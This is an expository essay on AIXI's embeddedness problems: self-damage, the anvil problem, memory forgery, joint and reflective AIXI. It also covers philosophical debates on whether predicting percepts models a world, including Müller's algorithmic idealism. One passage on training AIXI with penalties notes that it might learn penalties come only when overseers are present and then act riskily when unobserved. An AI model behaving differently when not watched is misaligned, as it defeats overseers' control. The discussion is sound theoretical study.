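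Hibbard's utility is also a function of the history, since the agent computes the probabilities of the hidden states from its actions and observations. It therefore fits Wyeth and Hutter's framework if later cycles count for progressively less. The framework allows an AIXI that prefers a clean floor to a photograph of one, but the designer has to supply a utility function that assigns different values to the histories each would produce.

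## Damage to the agent's own sensors, memory and hardware

A robot that prefers a clean floor to a photograph of one still needs a working camera, memory and processor, and a kitchen can damage all of them. AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can affect its calculations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. A real robot is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it models, so events in that world can affect its processor.

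### Bridge hypotheses and the anvil

Rob Bensinger argued on LessWrong that this makes AIXI the wrong ideal for a physical machine, however much computing power the machine has. In his example, a robot running AIXI earns rewards for scientific discoveries and drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender of AIXI, he attributes the problem to AIXI's lack of bridge hypotheses. A bridge hypothesis links physical states of the world to the agent's percepts, for example "I see red when this row of cells on the camera chip carries a charge". An agent with several such hypotheses could test them against each other and predict how its percepts would change if the chip overheated. AIXI instead has a single fixed rule that its percept is whatever the environment program prints.

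The diagnosis is too strong for sensors. An environment program can simulate the whole kitchen and then output what one particular simulated chip records, as the observer program does in Hutter's scheme. Such a program effectively contains a bridge hypothesis, because it specifies which chip supplies AIXI's observations. Different programs can read different chips, and AIXI can find out which program fits by covering a lens.

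Actions are harder to handle because a program that simulates the kitchen also needs a place for AIXI's actions to enter, such as the wire from the processor to the arm. A participant in a related discussion pointed out that if a laser then cuts the processor in half, the program still sets the voltage on the wire to whatever AIXI chooses, so the simulated arm keeps moving as AIXI chooses. Another program could stop the commands once the processor breaks, but that rule takes extra bits, and every percept so far fits without it.

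AIXI could therefore know that the anvil will crush the processor and still expect to keep giving orders. The critic in the dialogue isn't sure what else AIXI would expect, but suggests it might think that smashing the camera will get the lens out of its way, or that it will be able to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body.

Some commenters doubted that an agent needs separate bridge hypotheses. They favoured updateless decision theory, in which an agent works out which events in each possible universe depend logically on the output of its decision procedure. Such an agent would see an anvil falling on it as bad because hardly anything would depend on that output afterwards. Another participant replied that nobody had explained how the agent would find those events inside a universe, which is much of what a bridge hypothesis is for.

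### Is a blank stream always improbable?

Bensinger also argued that AIXI can never strongly expect its percepts to go blank. He claimed that for any program that prints the past and then blanks forever, there is a shorter one that prints the same past and then garbage.

The weights of short programs don't support this. The table starts with an ordinary program that predicts the first $n$ bits correctly and would continue in the same way. It gives the approximate number of bits that each change after bit $n$ adds to the program's length, ignoring constants that depend on the universal machine.

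| What follows bit $n$ | Extra bits |
|---|---|
| More of the same | 0 |
| Blanks forever | $K(n)$ |
| A particular random string of 1,000 bits | $K(n) + 1{,}000$ |
| Random bits copied from the program's input | $K(n)$ for the whole group |

If the sensory stream breaks, an endless run of blank bits is one of the most likely continuations, because a program that outputs only blanks is far shorter than one that outputs any particular string of garbage. The programs that copy random bits have about as much combined weight as the blank program at first, but each blank bit halves their weight relative to it. After 20 blank bits, their relative weight has fallen by a factor of about a million.

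Bensinger's case is stronger when a blank is compared with more of the same pictures. If $n$ is around a million, specifying the moment of the break takes perhaps 25 bits, which puts the odds at about 34 million to one against a blank at that moment. But this assumes that the break needs its own instruction. In a program that simulates the physics of the camera, a crushed camera sends no signal, so the blank follows from rules the program already has. The program would need an exception for a crushed camera to keep sending pictures, and if that exception takes 30 bits, the odds are about a billion to one in favour of the blank.

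The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* makes a similar point with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which Solomonoff induction should continue with 2 and then endless 0s. The critic accepts this but answers that a robot at the edge of a cliff has a much messier history, in which every run of 0s has eventually been followed by a 1 and every punishment has ended. This objection is fair for a robot that knows nothing about cameras, but a robot that has watched other cameras break can have a short program in which its own camera breaks too. That robot may correctly expect to go blind, but because of the wire it may also wrongly expect to keep moving its arms.

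### A specialist's reply

An anonymous specialist on AIXI rejected most of Bensinger's argument. The specialist saw no real distinction between the end of all observations and an endless observation of "nothing" with a fixed reward, perhaps the worst possible or a neutral one, and said that AIXI considers every computable version of this. The specialist accepted that AIXI might still drop the anvil before learning that anvils are harmful, but argued that any agent that has to learn might do the same, and that knowing its own algorithm would not help.

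The specialist treats damaged parts in the same way. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault swaps two motor commands, so that the order to stretch out the left arm moves the right one. An environment that behaves normally up to cycle 718 and swaps the commands afterwards is one more member of the hypothesis class. AIXI sees the wrong arm move and shifts its weight to that environment. The same goes for any computable change to a sensor, including one that goes dead. (Uncomputable distortions remain out of reach, for AIXI and for everyone else.)

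Damage to the processor differs from damage to the sensors and motors because it can change AIXI's choice itself. If the motor commands are swapped, AIXI records "left" but its camera shows the right arm moving, so it has a mismatch to explain. But if heat from the stove makes the processor select "right" when AIXI's formula would have selected "left", AIXI records "right", the right arm moves, and there is no mismatch. AIXI takes its past actions as given and infers nothing from them about how it chooses. After ten such episodes, it would know what follows from mistaken actions in a hot kitchen, but it would still plan as if it were going to choose perfectly next time, because each $\max$ in its formula stands for a perfect choice.

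The specialist thinks that people could keep AIXI out of danger as parents do with children, by giving it very low rewards whenever it goes near something harmful. AIXI explores only as much as it expects will increase its reward, so it might never test what it has been taught. The lack of a general guarantee that AIXI will eventually act well in every environment is an advantage in this case. However, the specialist warns that such control could be very hard to maintain for long.

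Bensinger's critic doubts this, because the training teaches AIXI what its trainers consider deadly, and AIXI will ignore the dangers they overlook. The training also teaches AIXI to expect small, brief penalties, so it might still jump off a cliff for a large enough reward at the bottom. AIXI could even learn that penalties come only when someone's hand is near the button, and try the cliff edge when nobody is there. The defender then suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. The critic answers that AIXI would either extend this false belief to harmless things and avoid them too, or abandon the belief as soon as it was tested.

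### The probability that percepts end

The defender finally proposes giving the environment programs a special symbol for death, or letting them halt. The critic objects that a program with a feature it has never used will be longer than one without it.

But AIXI's hypothesis class already contains programs that stop printing. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed reading the probability missing from a semimeasure as the agent's probability of death. On that reading, AIXI always assigns some probability to its own death, because Wood and colleagues' lower bound on the missing probability means that programs that stop always keep some share of the weight. That share may be tiny, but a program that reads its output off a simulated chip might well have nothing to read once the chip is destroyed, in which case it would stop right after the anvil hits.

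This reading makes the zero point of the reward scale important, because a dead agent's future reward counts as zero. Suppose the kitchen robot has 100 cycles left and expects an average reward of 0.7. A fatal anvil would reduce its expected total from 70 to 0. If every reward were lowered by 1, the robot would expect −0.3 per cycle, or −30 in total, and the anvil would raise that total to 0. The change turns the anvil from the robot's worst option into its best. It would not affect the choices of an agent that always lived out its full lifetime, because every total would fall by the same 100.

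The reading is optional, though, and Wyeth and Hutter's cautious rule for general utility functions does without it.

### An AIXI with a body

Nate Soares, another LessWrong contributor, asked what would happen if someone built such an agent. He used AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. AIXI*tl* needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, which is more than $10^{300}$ when $l$ is 1,000. It is also longer than $l$ bits, so its own hypothesis class excludes it, just as a class of computable environments excludes the uncomputable AIXI.

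Soares considered two ways to connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its hardware. If the output controls only the motors, AIXI*tl* can't rewrite its own program, and it fails at a game that rewards players for changing their own code to commit to an action in advance. If the output goes into its program memory, its first action may turn it into a different program, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* no longer apply. Soares thought it might be possible to train a variant that wins the game, but he did not know how.

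One commenter objected that the comparison was unfair because the simple program wins Soares's game only through its author's knowledge of the rules. The commenter argued that any agent that starts out ignorant of its own hardware would probably wreck itself if it could overwrite its code. Another commenter proposed a workaround in which the machine runs AIXI*tl* as a virtual agent whose output is a temporary program. The machine backs up AIXI*tl*, runs the temporary program in a language where every program halts, and then restores AIXI*tl* from the backup. This lets AIXI*tl* reprogram the robot any number of times. The commenter admitted that AIXI*tl* still wouldn't understand that it might die and would have no control over the backup it depends on.

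The discussion's closest example to an ordinary hardware fault is a cosmic ray that flips bits in the memory chip holding the agent's prediction code. AIXI*tl* might discover that the chip's contents match its own predictions. Soares's side argued that it still wouldn't pay a penny to protect the chip, because it would expect its predictions to continue even after someone wiped it. AIXI*tl* could learn to shield the chip if every flip led to lower rewards, but harmful flips are not guaranteed to do so.

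### When the environment can rewrite memory

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), model this worry formally. The agent keeps its unlimited computing power and its code is safe, but at each step the environment writes the agent's memory, a complete history of actions and observations that may be true or false. The agent chooses its next action based only on that history. A memory counts as true if it has the right number of entries and each earlier memory is the beginning of the next one.

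The agent's one way to detect a forgery is to work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If the recorded actions differ, someone has changed the record. Orseau and Ring also prove that an environment can evade this check any number of times. Suppose it lets the agent run normally for ten cycles, then deletes the last five from its memory and changes the final observation that remains. The remaining actions still match what the agent would have done, because it chose them all before the changed observation. If the environment keeps repeating this, then after 1,000 cycles the agent remembers about 500, and the environment has altered its memory about 100 times.

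A reliable watch would let the agent detect the missing cycles, so the environment would have to forge histories of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that it can do this to some agents forever. An agent rewarded for correct predictions soon settles into one routine if all its observations are 0s and another if they are all 1s. Once the environment can compute both routines, it can switch the agent's memory between the two pasts at every step, and each past will contain exactly the actions the agent would have taken given those observations. The same trick can work on AIXI, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles on a computable behaviour. Encrypting the memory would help only if the environment gives the agent a way to write to it.

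A knowledge-seeking agent may be harder to fool, because an environment can't forge the agent's past indefinitely without predicting its actions. Those actions cannot be predictable. If they were, two environments could differ only in what follows an action the agent never takes, and the agent would never find out which one it was in, which would contradict a proof that it learns its environment. However, Orseau and Ring have not ruled out that an environment could disguise a true history by systematically rewriting its symbols.

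The paper's other theorem concerns deterministic agents, which never act at random. If someone resets a deterministic robot's memory to the same state every evening, it does the same thing every day. The environment in the proof records which action the agent takes the second time and afterwards gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The deterministic agent never earns anything, while an agent that chooses at random among ten actions earns 0.9 per step on average. (The paper gives the random agent's average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right only if there are two, but the conclusion is the same.) AIXI is deterministic, which is no disadvantage when its memory can only grow, but if others can reset its memory, it can do worse than an agent that acts at random.

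### The probability of a memory

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask how it came to have that memory. It can't even be sure how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose the following probability for a memory $m$:

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $q_t$ is the memory that $q$ produces at step $t$. The numbers $\gamma_t$, which sum to $\Gamma$, give later steps less weight because no probability distribution can be uniform over infinitely many steps. Each environment's term measures how well that environment explains the present memory.

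Suppose two environments have equal prior weight, and $\gamma_t$ is 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second and so on. One environment writes the same memory at every step, and the other writes that memory only at step three. The first contributes 1 and the second 1/8, so the agent should think the first environment, where its memory never changes, is eight times as likely as the second.

Adding actions causes a regress. To choose well now, the agent has to predict what it will do after the next step, when it may have forgotten this one. Its later self will in turn have to work out what it did earlier. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, as if the agent had acted at random.

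This has an odd consequence in one of Orseau and Ring's examples, which compares two environments. The first stores the agent's actions exactly as they happened. The second always writes a memory of 100 ones, whatever the agent does. If the agent finds 100 ones in its memory, the first environment gets a factor of $2^{-100}$, because only one of the $2^{100}$ possible action sequences is all ones. The second is penalized only for the length of the description "100 ones", perhaps 13 bits plus a constant. An agent that really had pressed the same button 100 times would therefore conclude that its memory was almost certainly false. They suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

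### Uncertain evidence

Their agent can doubt its past, but it still takes the present content of its memory as certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule in the 1960s for evidence that is itself uncertain. If the possible pieces of evidence are $E_1, E_2, \dots$ and new experience gives them the probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, then a hypothesis $H$ gets the probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\, q_i$$

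Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the $q_i$ is 1.

Suppose the kitchen floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and the camera is right 90% of the time. A picture of a dirty floor makes the floor 90% likely to be dirty. But the robot has only a record of the picture, on a chip that has been overheating, and is only 80% sure that the picture really showed dirt. Jeffrey's rule gives

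$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The rule gives no way to derive the 80%. It also requires that the new experience leave $P(H \mid E_i)$ unchanged, a condition that would fail if the heat that damaged the chip had also damaged the camera.

A robot with a model of its memory chip doesn't need a special rule, because it can treat the record, instead of the picture, as its certain evidence. If the chip stores the wrong value 20% of the time, ordinary conditioning on a record of "dirty" also gives a probability of 0.74 that the floor is dirty. Having the model helps when the robot gets a second chip with independent faults. If that chip also stores "dirty", the odds that the picture showed dirt rise to 16 to 1, and the probability that the floor is dirty rises to about 0.85. Someone who used Jeffrey's rule and entered 80% again would stay at 0.74.

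AIXI could use this method for a memory card it reads through its camera, because the card's contents arrive as percepts, but not for the history in its own formula. A physical approximation could store several copies of its history and compare them, but the hardware running the comparison can fail too.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world, which is to make it predict its actions along with its percepts. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal prior for the whole sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$ and obtains its forecasts from

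$$\frac{M(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t)}{M(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI treats the agent's own actions as evidence. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which the lens is greasy and the robot wipes it 90% of the time, and one in which the lens is clean and the robot wipes it 10% of the time. When the agent chooses to wipe the lens, the odds that it is greasy rise to 9 to 1 before a new picture arrives, whereas for ordinary AIXI they stay even.

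Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that no program in its hypothesis class can carry out, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't cover them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analyze the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. If an adversary chooses the presses, the presses and rewards form the stream of repeated bits that Lattimore and colleagues studied. Their result carries over, so for some sequences of presses, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount. The probability of the whole run of correct rewards is the product of these probabilities, so it goes to zero in the long run. A shortfall of 10% on 100 occasions, for example, reduces it to about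 0.00003. Ordinary AIXI's mixture always gives the run at least some fixed positive probability, because this environment is in its class. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's, and they conjecture that AIXI's does not dominate the joint one either.

As with the repeated bits, joint AIXI does not come to expect the wrong reward. If a break in the predictions means death, it keeps assigning a non-negligible probability to dying after an ordinary button press.

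Normalizing the predictions removes the failure. The normalized joint mixture learns every deterministic computable environment in which the percepts never stop, whatever actions the adversary picks. Since an environment includes the sensor, this result covers systematic faults, such as a camera that inverts every twentieth picture. Whether it extends to random errors is still an open question. The failure may also matter less than it seems, because the sequences of presses that cause it are uncomputable and joint AIXI might never produce one, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

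Wyeth and Hutter also assess more elaborate repairs:

| Repair | What it changes | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | The hypothesis class includes machines that can ask an oracle about machines like themselves, so the agent's own behaviour is in the class | An excellent approach that a computer can approximate in the limit, though it still assumes unlimited computing and leaves self-improvement unclear |
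| Self-AIXI | The agent learns which policy it follows as well as which environment it is in, and plans one step ahead | Works if its own policy is in the class, which reflective oracles can ensure |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape | Seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence |

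Only the last of these exposes the agent's hardware to damage. The other two, like joint AIXI, address how an agent can predict itself.

### Embedded universal agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops joint prediction much further. Its agents spread belief over "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's next action as well as its next percept. The paper uses either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, to make the class of universes large enough to include ones that contain such agents. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. For a noisy camera, this guarantee has the same limits as Solomonoff's theorem.

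Meulemans and colleagues' agents can also learn about themselves from similar minds, which Bensinger's critic said AIXI could not do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than the separate descriptions of its parts added together. Suppose a robot's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and a kitchen containing an identical robot takes 1,500. A program for the whole can use the same 1,000 bits for both robots, so it needs about 1,500 bits instead of 2,500. They prove that every Solomonoff prior over universes links agents to their surroundings in this way, whichever universal machine defines it.

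They apply this mainly to games between agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same program can each treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate. The same reasoning might help with the anvil problem. A robot that has seen an identical robot stop moving under an anvil could give high weight to a universe in which its own commands would also stop if an anvil fell on it, because one piece of code describes both machines. This is an extrapolation, since none of their theorems deals with this case.

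Predicting a breakdown is useful only if the agent uses the prediction when it plans. Suppose the kitchen robot's record shows that working next to the stove scrambles its choices for the following nine cycles. A cycle by the stove earns 1 and a cycle in the cool corner earns 0.7. In each of the next nine cycles, the robot earns 0.8 if its choices are sound and 0.2 if they are scrambled. An agent that assumes it will always choose well expects a total of 8.2 from the stove and 7.9 from the corner, so it goes to the stove. An agent that uses its own record to predict its later actions expects only 2.8 from the stove, so it goes to the corner.

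The ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues belongs to the first kind. When it plans, it replaces its predictions of its own actions with the best policy it can find. Self-AIXI belongs to the second kind, as do the versions of their agent that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. Using a construction based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, Meulemans and colleagues prove that for some universal machines, an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead never comes to act as well as its own beliefs would allow.

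They explicitly leave out of their requirements the case in which the environment, or the agent itself, modifies the agent's policy. A universe with a stove that scrambles the agent's choices can still be in their class, and the theorem on predictions would apply to it, but their results on behaviour assume that the agent follows its own plan. They also assume that the agent has an accurate record of its past actions and percepts, so the theory doesn't cover a flipped bit in its memory.

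## Philosophical arguments over whether predicting sense data is modelling a world

Calling a camera or a memory chip wrong means comparing it with how things really are. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a theory that predicts well also describes reality. Scientific realists hold that a good theory describes what exists, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists hold that a theory only has to predict observations, and that "electron" may be just a useful step in a calculation.

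Two theories can predict the same observations but differ on what exists, so realists need something besides accurate predictions to choose between them. Some enthusiasts for Solomonoff induction would use program length, because they think the shortest program that reproduces our observations is probably a true description of the world that caused them.

### Programs without labels

A critic in several online discussions accepted that Solomonoff induction can predict, but denied that it can be used to learn what is real, because it contains programs and not descriptions. Physics students learn from their teachers that the letters in $F=ma$ stand for force, mass and acceleration. The formula for electrical power, $P=IV$, has the same form, and neither formula shows which subject it is about.

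Programs are one step further from the world than equations. An instruction such as "add 1 to register A" is about the computer. A programmer may call a variable MASS, but renaming it X7 doesn't change the program's output, and machine code has no such names. To find an electron in a machine-code program, someone would first have to recover the equations behind the code and then decide what they describe. No known algorithm does either job reliably. The critic concluded that if people do the interpreting, we don't learn about the world from the formal method.

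Writing the programs in a language whose terms already have a meaning would settle in advance part of what the method was supposed to find out. Some programming languages build a program out of objects with properties, which would favour a world made of things, and others build it out of procedures, which would favour a world made of processes.

The programs do lack labels, as the critic says, but that alone cannot show that they describe nothing, because nerve cells also lack labels and people still have beliefs about the world.

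### Is a shorter program more likely to be true?

The critic also objected to using program length to choose between theories. If two programs will always print the same data, the shorter one predicts no better, so a realist who prefers it must think it is more likely to be true. But there are many measures of simplicity, and counting the letters in an English description of each theory might produce a different ranking.

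One measure of simplicity, the number of independent claims a theory makes, is clearly connected with truth. If each claim is 90% likely, a theory with ten claims is about 35% likely to be true, and one with twenty is about 12% likely. This argument does not apply to program length, because a program's instructions are not claims about the world.

The critic also mistakenly thought that the method favours short programs only so that it can finish its calculation. The ideal method never finishes. Long programs generally get little weight because the total weight is limited, but if we ranked theories by their number of letters, theories with many letters would get little weight for the same reason. The limit is therefore no reason to rank theories by program length in particular.

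In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, whereas in a collapse interpretation only one outcome occurs, at random. Some people have argued that Solomonoff induction favours many worlds because that interpretation needs no rule for collapse. But a program has to print one observer's data. After 1,000 measurements with two equally likely outcomes, a many-worlds program needs 1,000 bits to pick out the observer's branch, as many as a collapse program needs for the random outcomes. Which program is shorter then depends on whether the rule for collapse is longer than the rule for picking out a branch, and the answer can change with the universal machine.

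### What a short program shares with the world

Defenders of the realist reading can answer that labels don't matter. If the data are rich enough, a short program that reproduces them will often have to compute something with the same structure as the world that produced them. For example, when twenty sensors follow one hidden bit, a program without anything like that bit would be far longer than a program with it.

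This reply goes further than an instrumentalist would ask. Suppose the kitchen robot leaves the kitchen for good at step 1,000,000. Program A goes on simulating the empty kitchen, while program B deletes it at that step, and both print the same percepts forever. If B needs 25 extra bits to specify when to delete the kitchen, A has about 34 million times as much weight. Deleting the kitchen may save running time, but the universal prior ignores running time. The prior therefore favours a program in which the kitchen continues to exist unobserved.

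No later percept can confirm this preference, though. It comes entirely from the prior, and A would be the longer program on a machine that deletes unused rooms by default. An instrumentalist would also say that A and B are the same hypothesis.

The structure that a program shares with the world may also be thin. Imagine a distant camera filming a lamp on the rim of a turning wheel, seen from the side. The lamp moves back and forth along a line, and its position at time $t$ is

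$$x(t) = A\cos(\omega t)$$

where $A$ is the radius of the wheel and $\omega$ its speed of rotation. A lamp on a spring can move in exactly the same way. The shortest program for either film probably computes a cosine, with the right width and the right rhythm, but it contains neither a wheel nor a spring. If the camera then moves so that it faces the wheel, the lamp on the rim traces a circle, and the program needs a second coordinate. Richer data put more of the world's structure into the program, but they don't tell us what the structure is made of. Some philosophers, known as structural realists, think that science never tells us more than this.

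Even the structure can be hard to find. Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length and ignores their running time, so a short program may compute the kitchen very indirectly, as Hutter's fixed universe program does when it runs every possible program in turn.

### What the guarantees justify

Sterkenburg doesn't discuss realism, but his analysis of prediction matters for arguments that move from prediction to realism. He traces the reliability of Solomonoff induction to the universal prior's dominance over every predictor in its mixture. Dominance concerns only the probabilities of strings, so it doesn't depend on what the programs contain.

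A toy prior shows why this is awkward for a realist. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to an endless run of 0s and 1/2 to an endless run of 1s. We can write it as an average of two laws, "always 0" and "always 1", or as a single law, "toss a coin once and repeat the result forever". After a first 1, both versions predict 1s with certainty. In the first version, the observer has discovered which law governs the world, while in the second there was only one law and the observer has learned how the toss came out. Because the predictions are the same, we cannot use them to determine which of these happened.

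Real Solomonoff priors have the same freedom. Suppose the universal machine's input comes from a biased coin that lands heads two times out of three. A ten-bit program of all heads then has 1,024 times the weight of one of all tails, although both are equally long. Sterkenburg proved in 2017 that one can write every Solomonoff prior with this coin and a suitably different machine. Every prediction stays the same, but a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone.

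He is also cautious about the predictions because he finds it hard to judge whether nature's data always have a computable source. He concludes that every method a computer can run makes assumptions about its data that have no absolute justification, and that researchers should therefore identify those assumptions.

### A dilemma about convergence

A realist might hope that enough data would make the choice of universal machine irrelevant. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) examines whether this is true for predictions. On some machines, the shortest program that prints ten 0s goes on to print 1s, so an observer who has seen ten 0s may expect a 1. The standard answer is that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero as the data come in.

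Even if this answer succeeds, it covers only events in the data stream. The abandoned kitchen's continued existence is not such an event, so two observers with different machines can come to agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the kitchen exists.

Neth objects that the answer fails for agents that could exist. Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, so their defenders recommend computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can assign probability zero to different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed to converge.

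He gives a pair of distributions that behave like this. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so it gives an endless run of 0s probability 0. The other gives that run probability 1. If a camera sends only 0s, then after a million bits the first distribution still gives the next 0 probability 1/2, while the second gives it probability 1. An agent with the first distribution would regard the camera as a source of static, while an agent with the second could regard it as a working camera in a dark room. More data would never make their predictions converge. The fair-coin predictor is a very crude approximation, but Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine.

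Neth doubts that any physical agent could have the uncomputable prior, even if it used the approximation only to report its beliefs. Designers could also require approximations to agree about what is impossible, but they would then have to rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. Neth also mentions that someone must first choose how to turn events in the world into a string of bits.

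### Starting from the observer

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024), the physicist who tried to rank universal machines in 2010, builds a theory of physical reality on prediction. His basic question is what an observer should expect to experience next, and he treats the external world as something to derive from the answer.

Müller motivates this with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate it on a computer. She wants to know whether she will wake up in the simulation. The simulated person will say she has, whether or not the original patient has simply died, so nobody else can check. A complete description of the hospital and the computer doesn't settle it either. Many physicalists, who think the physical facts are all the facts, would say there is no real question. Müller thinks a theory should answer it, because the patient is about to find out whether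 she wakes up.

Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), the updated version of the paper, states two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment, including what follows about its past and future, depends only on its "self state", the pattern that it is at that moment. The second is that an agent moves from one self state to another at random, with an objective likelihood defined by a universal method of induction.

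A self state can belong to something that isn't conscious, such as a hard disk or, under a suitable encoding, the Earth. In his talk *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller also sets aside what it feels like to see red and limits the theory to observations that someone could put into words.

In the simplest version, which Müller calls the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits that grows one bit at a time. The normalized universal prior gives the probability of each new bit. Solomonoff used $M$ to guess what an unknown world would do next, whereas Müller treats it as the law that determines what happens to the observer, with no world behind it.

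An apparent world then follows from a theorem. Let $\mu$ be any computable distribution over strings. If the observer's bits follow $M$, then with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\big|M(b \mid x_1\dots x_n)-\mu(b \mid x_1\dots x_n)\big| = 0$$

for both values of the next bit $b$. The reason is easiest to see if we write $M$ as a weighted average. Drawing bits from an average gives the same results as first drawing one of its members by lottery and then letting that member produce all the bits. The lottery picks $\mu$ with a probability of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem does the rest.

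A program that computes $\mu$ has working memory as well as output. It starts in a simple state and develops by fixed probabilistic rules, and Müller identifies this computation with what we call the external world. An observer whose experiences follow $\mu$ can explain a pain in the foot by a falling brick, because the program contains something that behaves like a brick. But Müller does not think any machine runs the program, and he calls such computations "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". The lottery over worlds and the law without worlds are two ways of writing the same probabilities, much like the two versions of the toy prior.

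### How two observers come to share a world

Suppose Alice's apparent world contains her friend Bob. Her world gives probabilities for what the Bob she sees will record next, while Bob's self state gives probabilities for what he will experience next. In ordinary physics these probabilities are obviously the same, but Müller has to prove that they are.

His proof uses the convergence theorem again. If Alice's world is computable, the bits that Bob records there have a computable distribution. So as Bob's record grows, the probabilities that $M$ assigns from his self state alone converge to the ones in Alice's world. When Alice sees Bob watching a sunrise, Bob almost certainly experiences one, and in this sense they share a world.

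This requires Bob's record to contain enough information. If describing Alice's world and Bob's place in it takes 1,000 bits, but Bob's whole record compresses to 50 bits, his record can't single out that world, and the two sets of probabilities may differ.

Müller imagines a person, Charlie, simulated on a computer. Her memories are rich enough to support the simple world of the simulation. The operator then puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The figure on the screen will be astonished, but Charlie's self state just before the change contained no trace of a rabbit. The probabilities of what Charlie herself experiences next depend only on that state, so she will most likely go on experiencing a world without a rabbit. Müller calls the figure on the screen a "probabilistic changeling". By similar reasoning, he claims that switching off a simulation that receives nothing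 from outside does not end the lives of the people in it.

### Objections to algorithmic idealism

This view can look like solipsism because it starts from one observer's experience. Müller replies that it contains infinitely many self states, none more real than the others, and that the question "how many observers are there?" has no exact answer. This avoids solipsism but requires denying that any one world is the real one.

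A second objection is that our experiences look too complicated for the universal prior, which favours simple strings, since we see long irregular sequences of coin tosses. Müller answers that the process has to be simple, but its typical results do not. This answer is sound, because a short program that copies random bits is simple and typically produces irregular output.

Müller's theory is harder to test. He argues that success in experiments that everyone can check would support its claims about experiences that only one person can have. But the convergence theorem guarantees that the theory will agree with any computable physics in the long run, so such success cannot favour it over ordinary realism. He also points out that the theory derives what other theories assume, that observers tend to find simple probabilistic laws, and that it would have failed if it had predicted large fluctuations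 in those laws. However, the derivation depends on the second postulate, which makes program length part of a law of nature. Müller does not explain why that law should hold, so he has not answered the critic who asked what program length has to do with truth.

The choice of universal machine also causes problems for Müller's theory, which is meant to describe what an observer should expect next. Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness, but the remaining predictions are mostly about the long run. For an observer with a fixed, finite record, different machines can give very different probabilities for the next bit.

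An observer in the bit model never forgets, because each self state contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a model in which information can disappear. The current proofs therefore do not cover an observer with a failing memory. The bit model also has no actions of the kind AIXI chooses. Müller regards choice as a higher-level phenomenon, as it is in ordinary physics.

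### What "sensory error" means on each view

For an instrumentalist, "the lens is greasy" summarises predictions that the spot in the image will vanish if the robot wipes the lens and that a second camera will not show it. If every sensor were inverted in a way that no percept could reveal, the instrumentalist would say that nothing was wrong. On this view, Solomonoff induction can handle every sensory error, because a fault counts as an error only if it affects later percepts.

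A realist would say that the inverted sensors are all wrong, even if nobody could ever find out, because an error is a mismatch between a reading and the thing it measures. To find an error in AIXI's programs, a realist has to say which variable represents the floor, and this requires a bridge hypothesis or some other interpretation that the prior does not supply.

On Müller's view, the image is part of the observer's self state, the floor is part of the computation that serves as its world, and an error is a mismatch between the two. An observer can still correct for a greasy lens in the usual way. But if two computations predict the same experiences and place the fault differently, neither is the true one, and there is no fact about which reading was mistaken.

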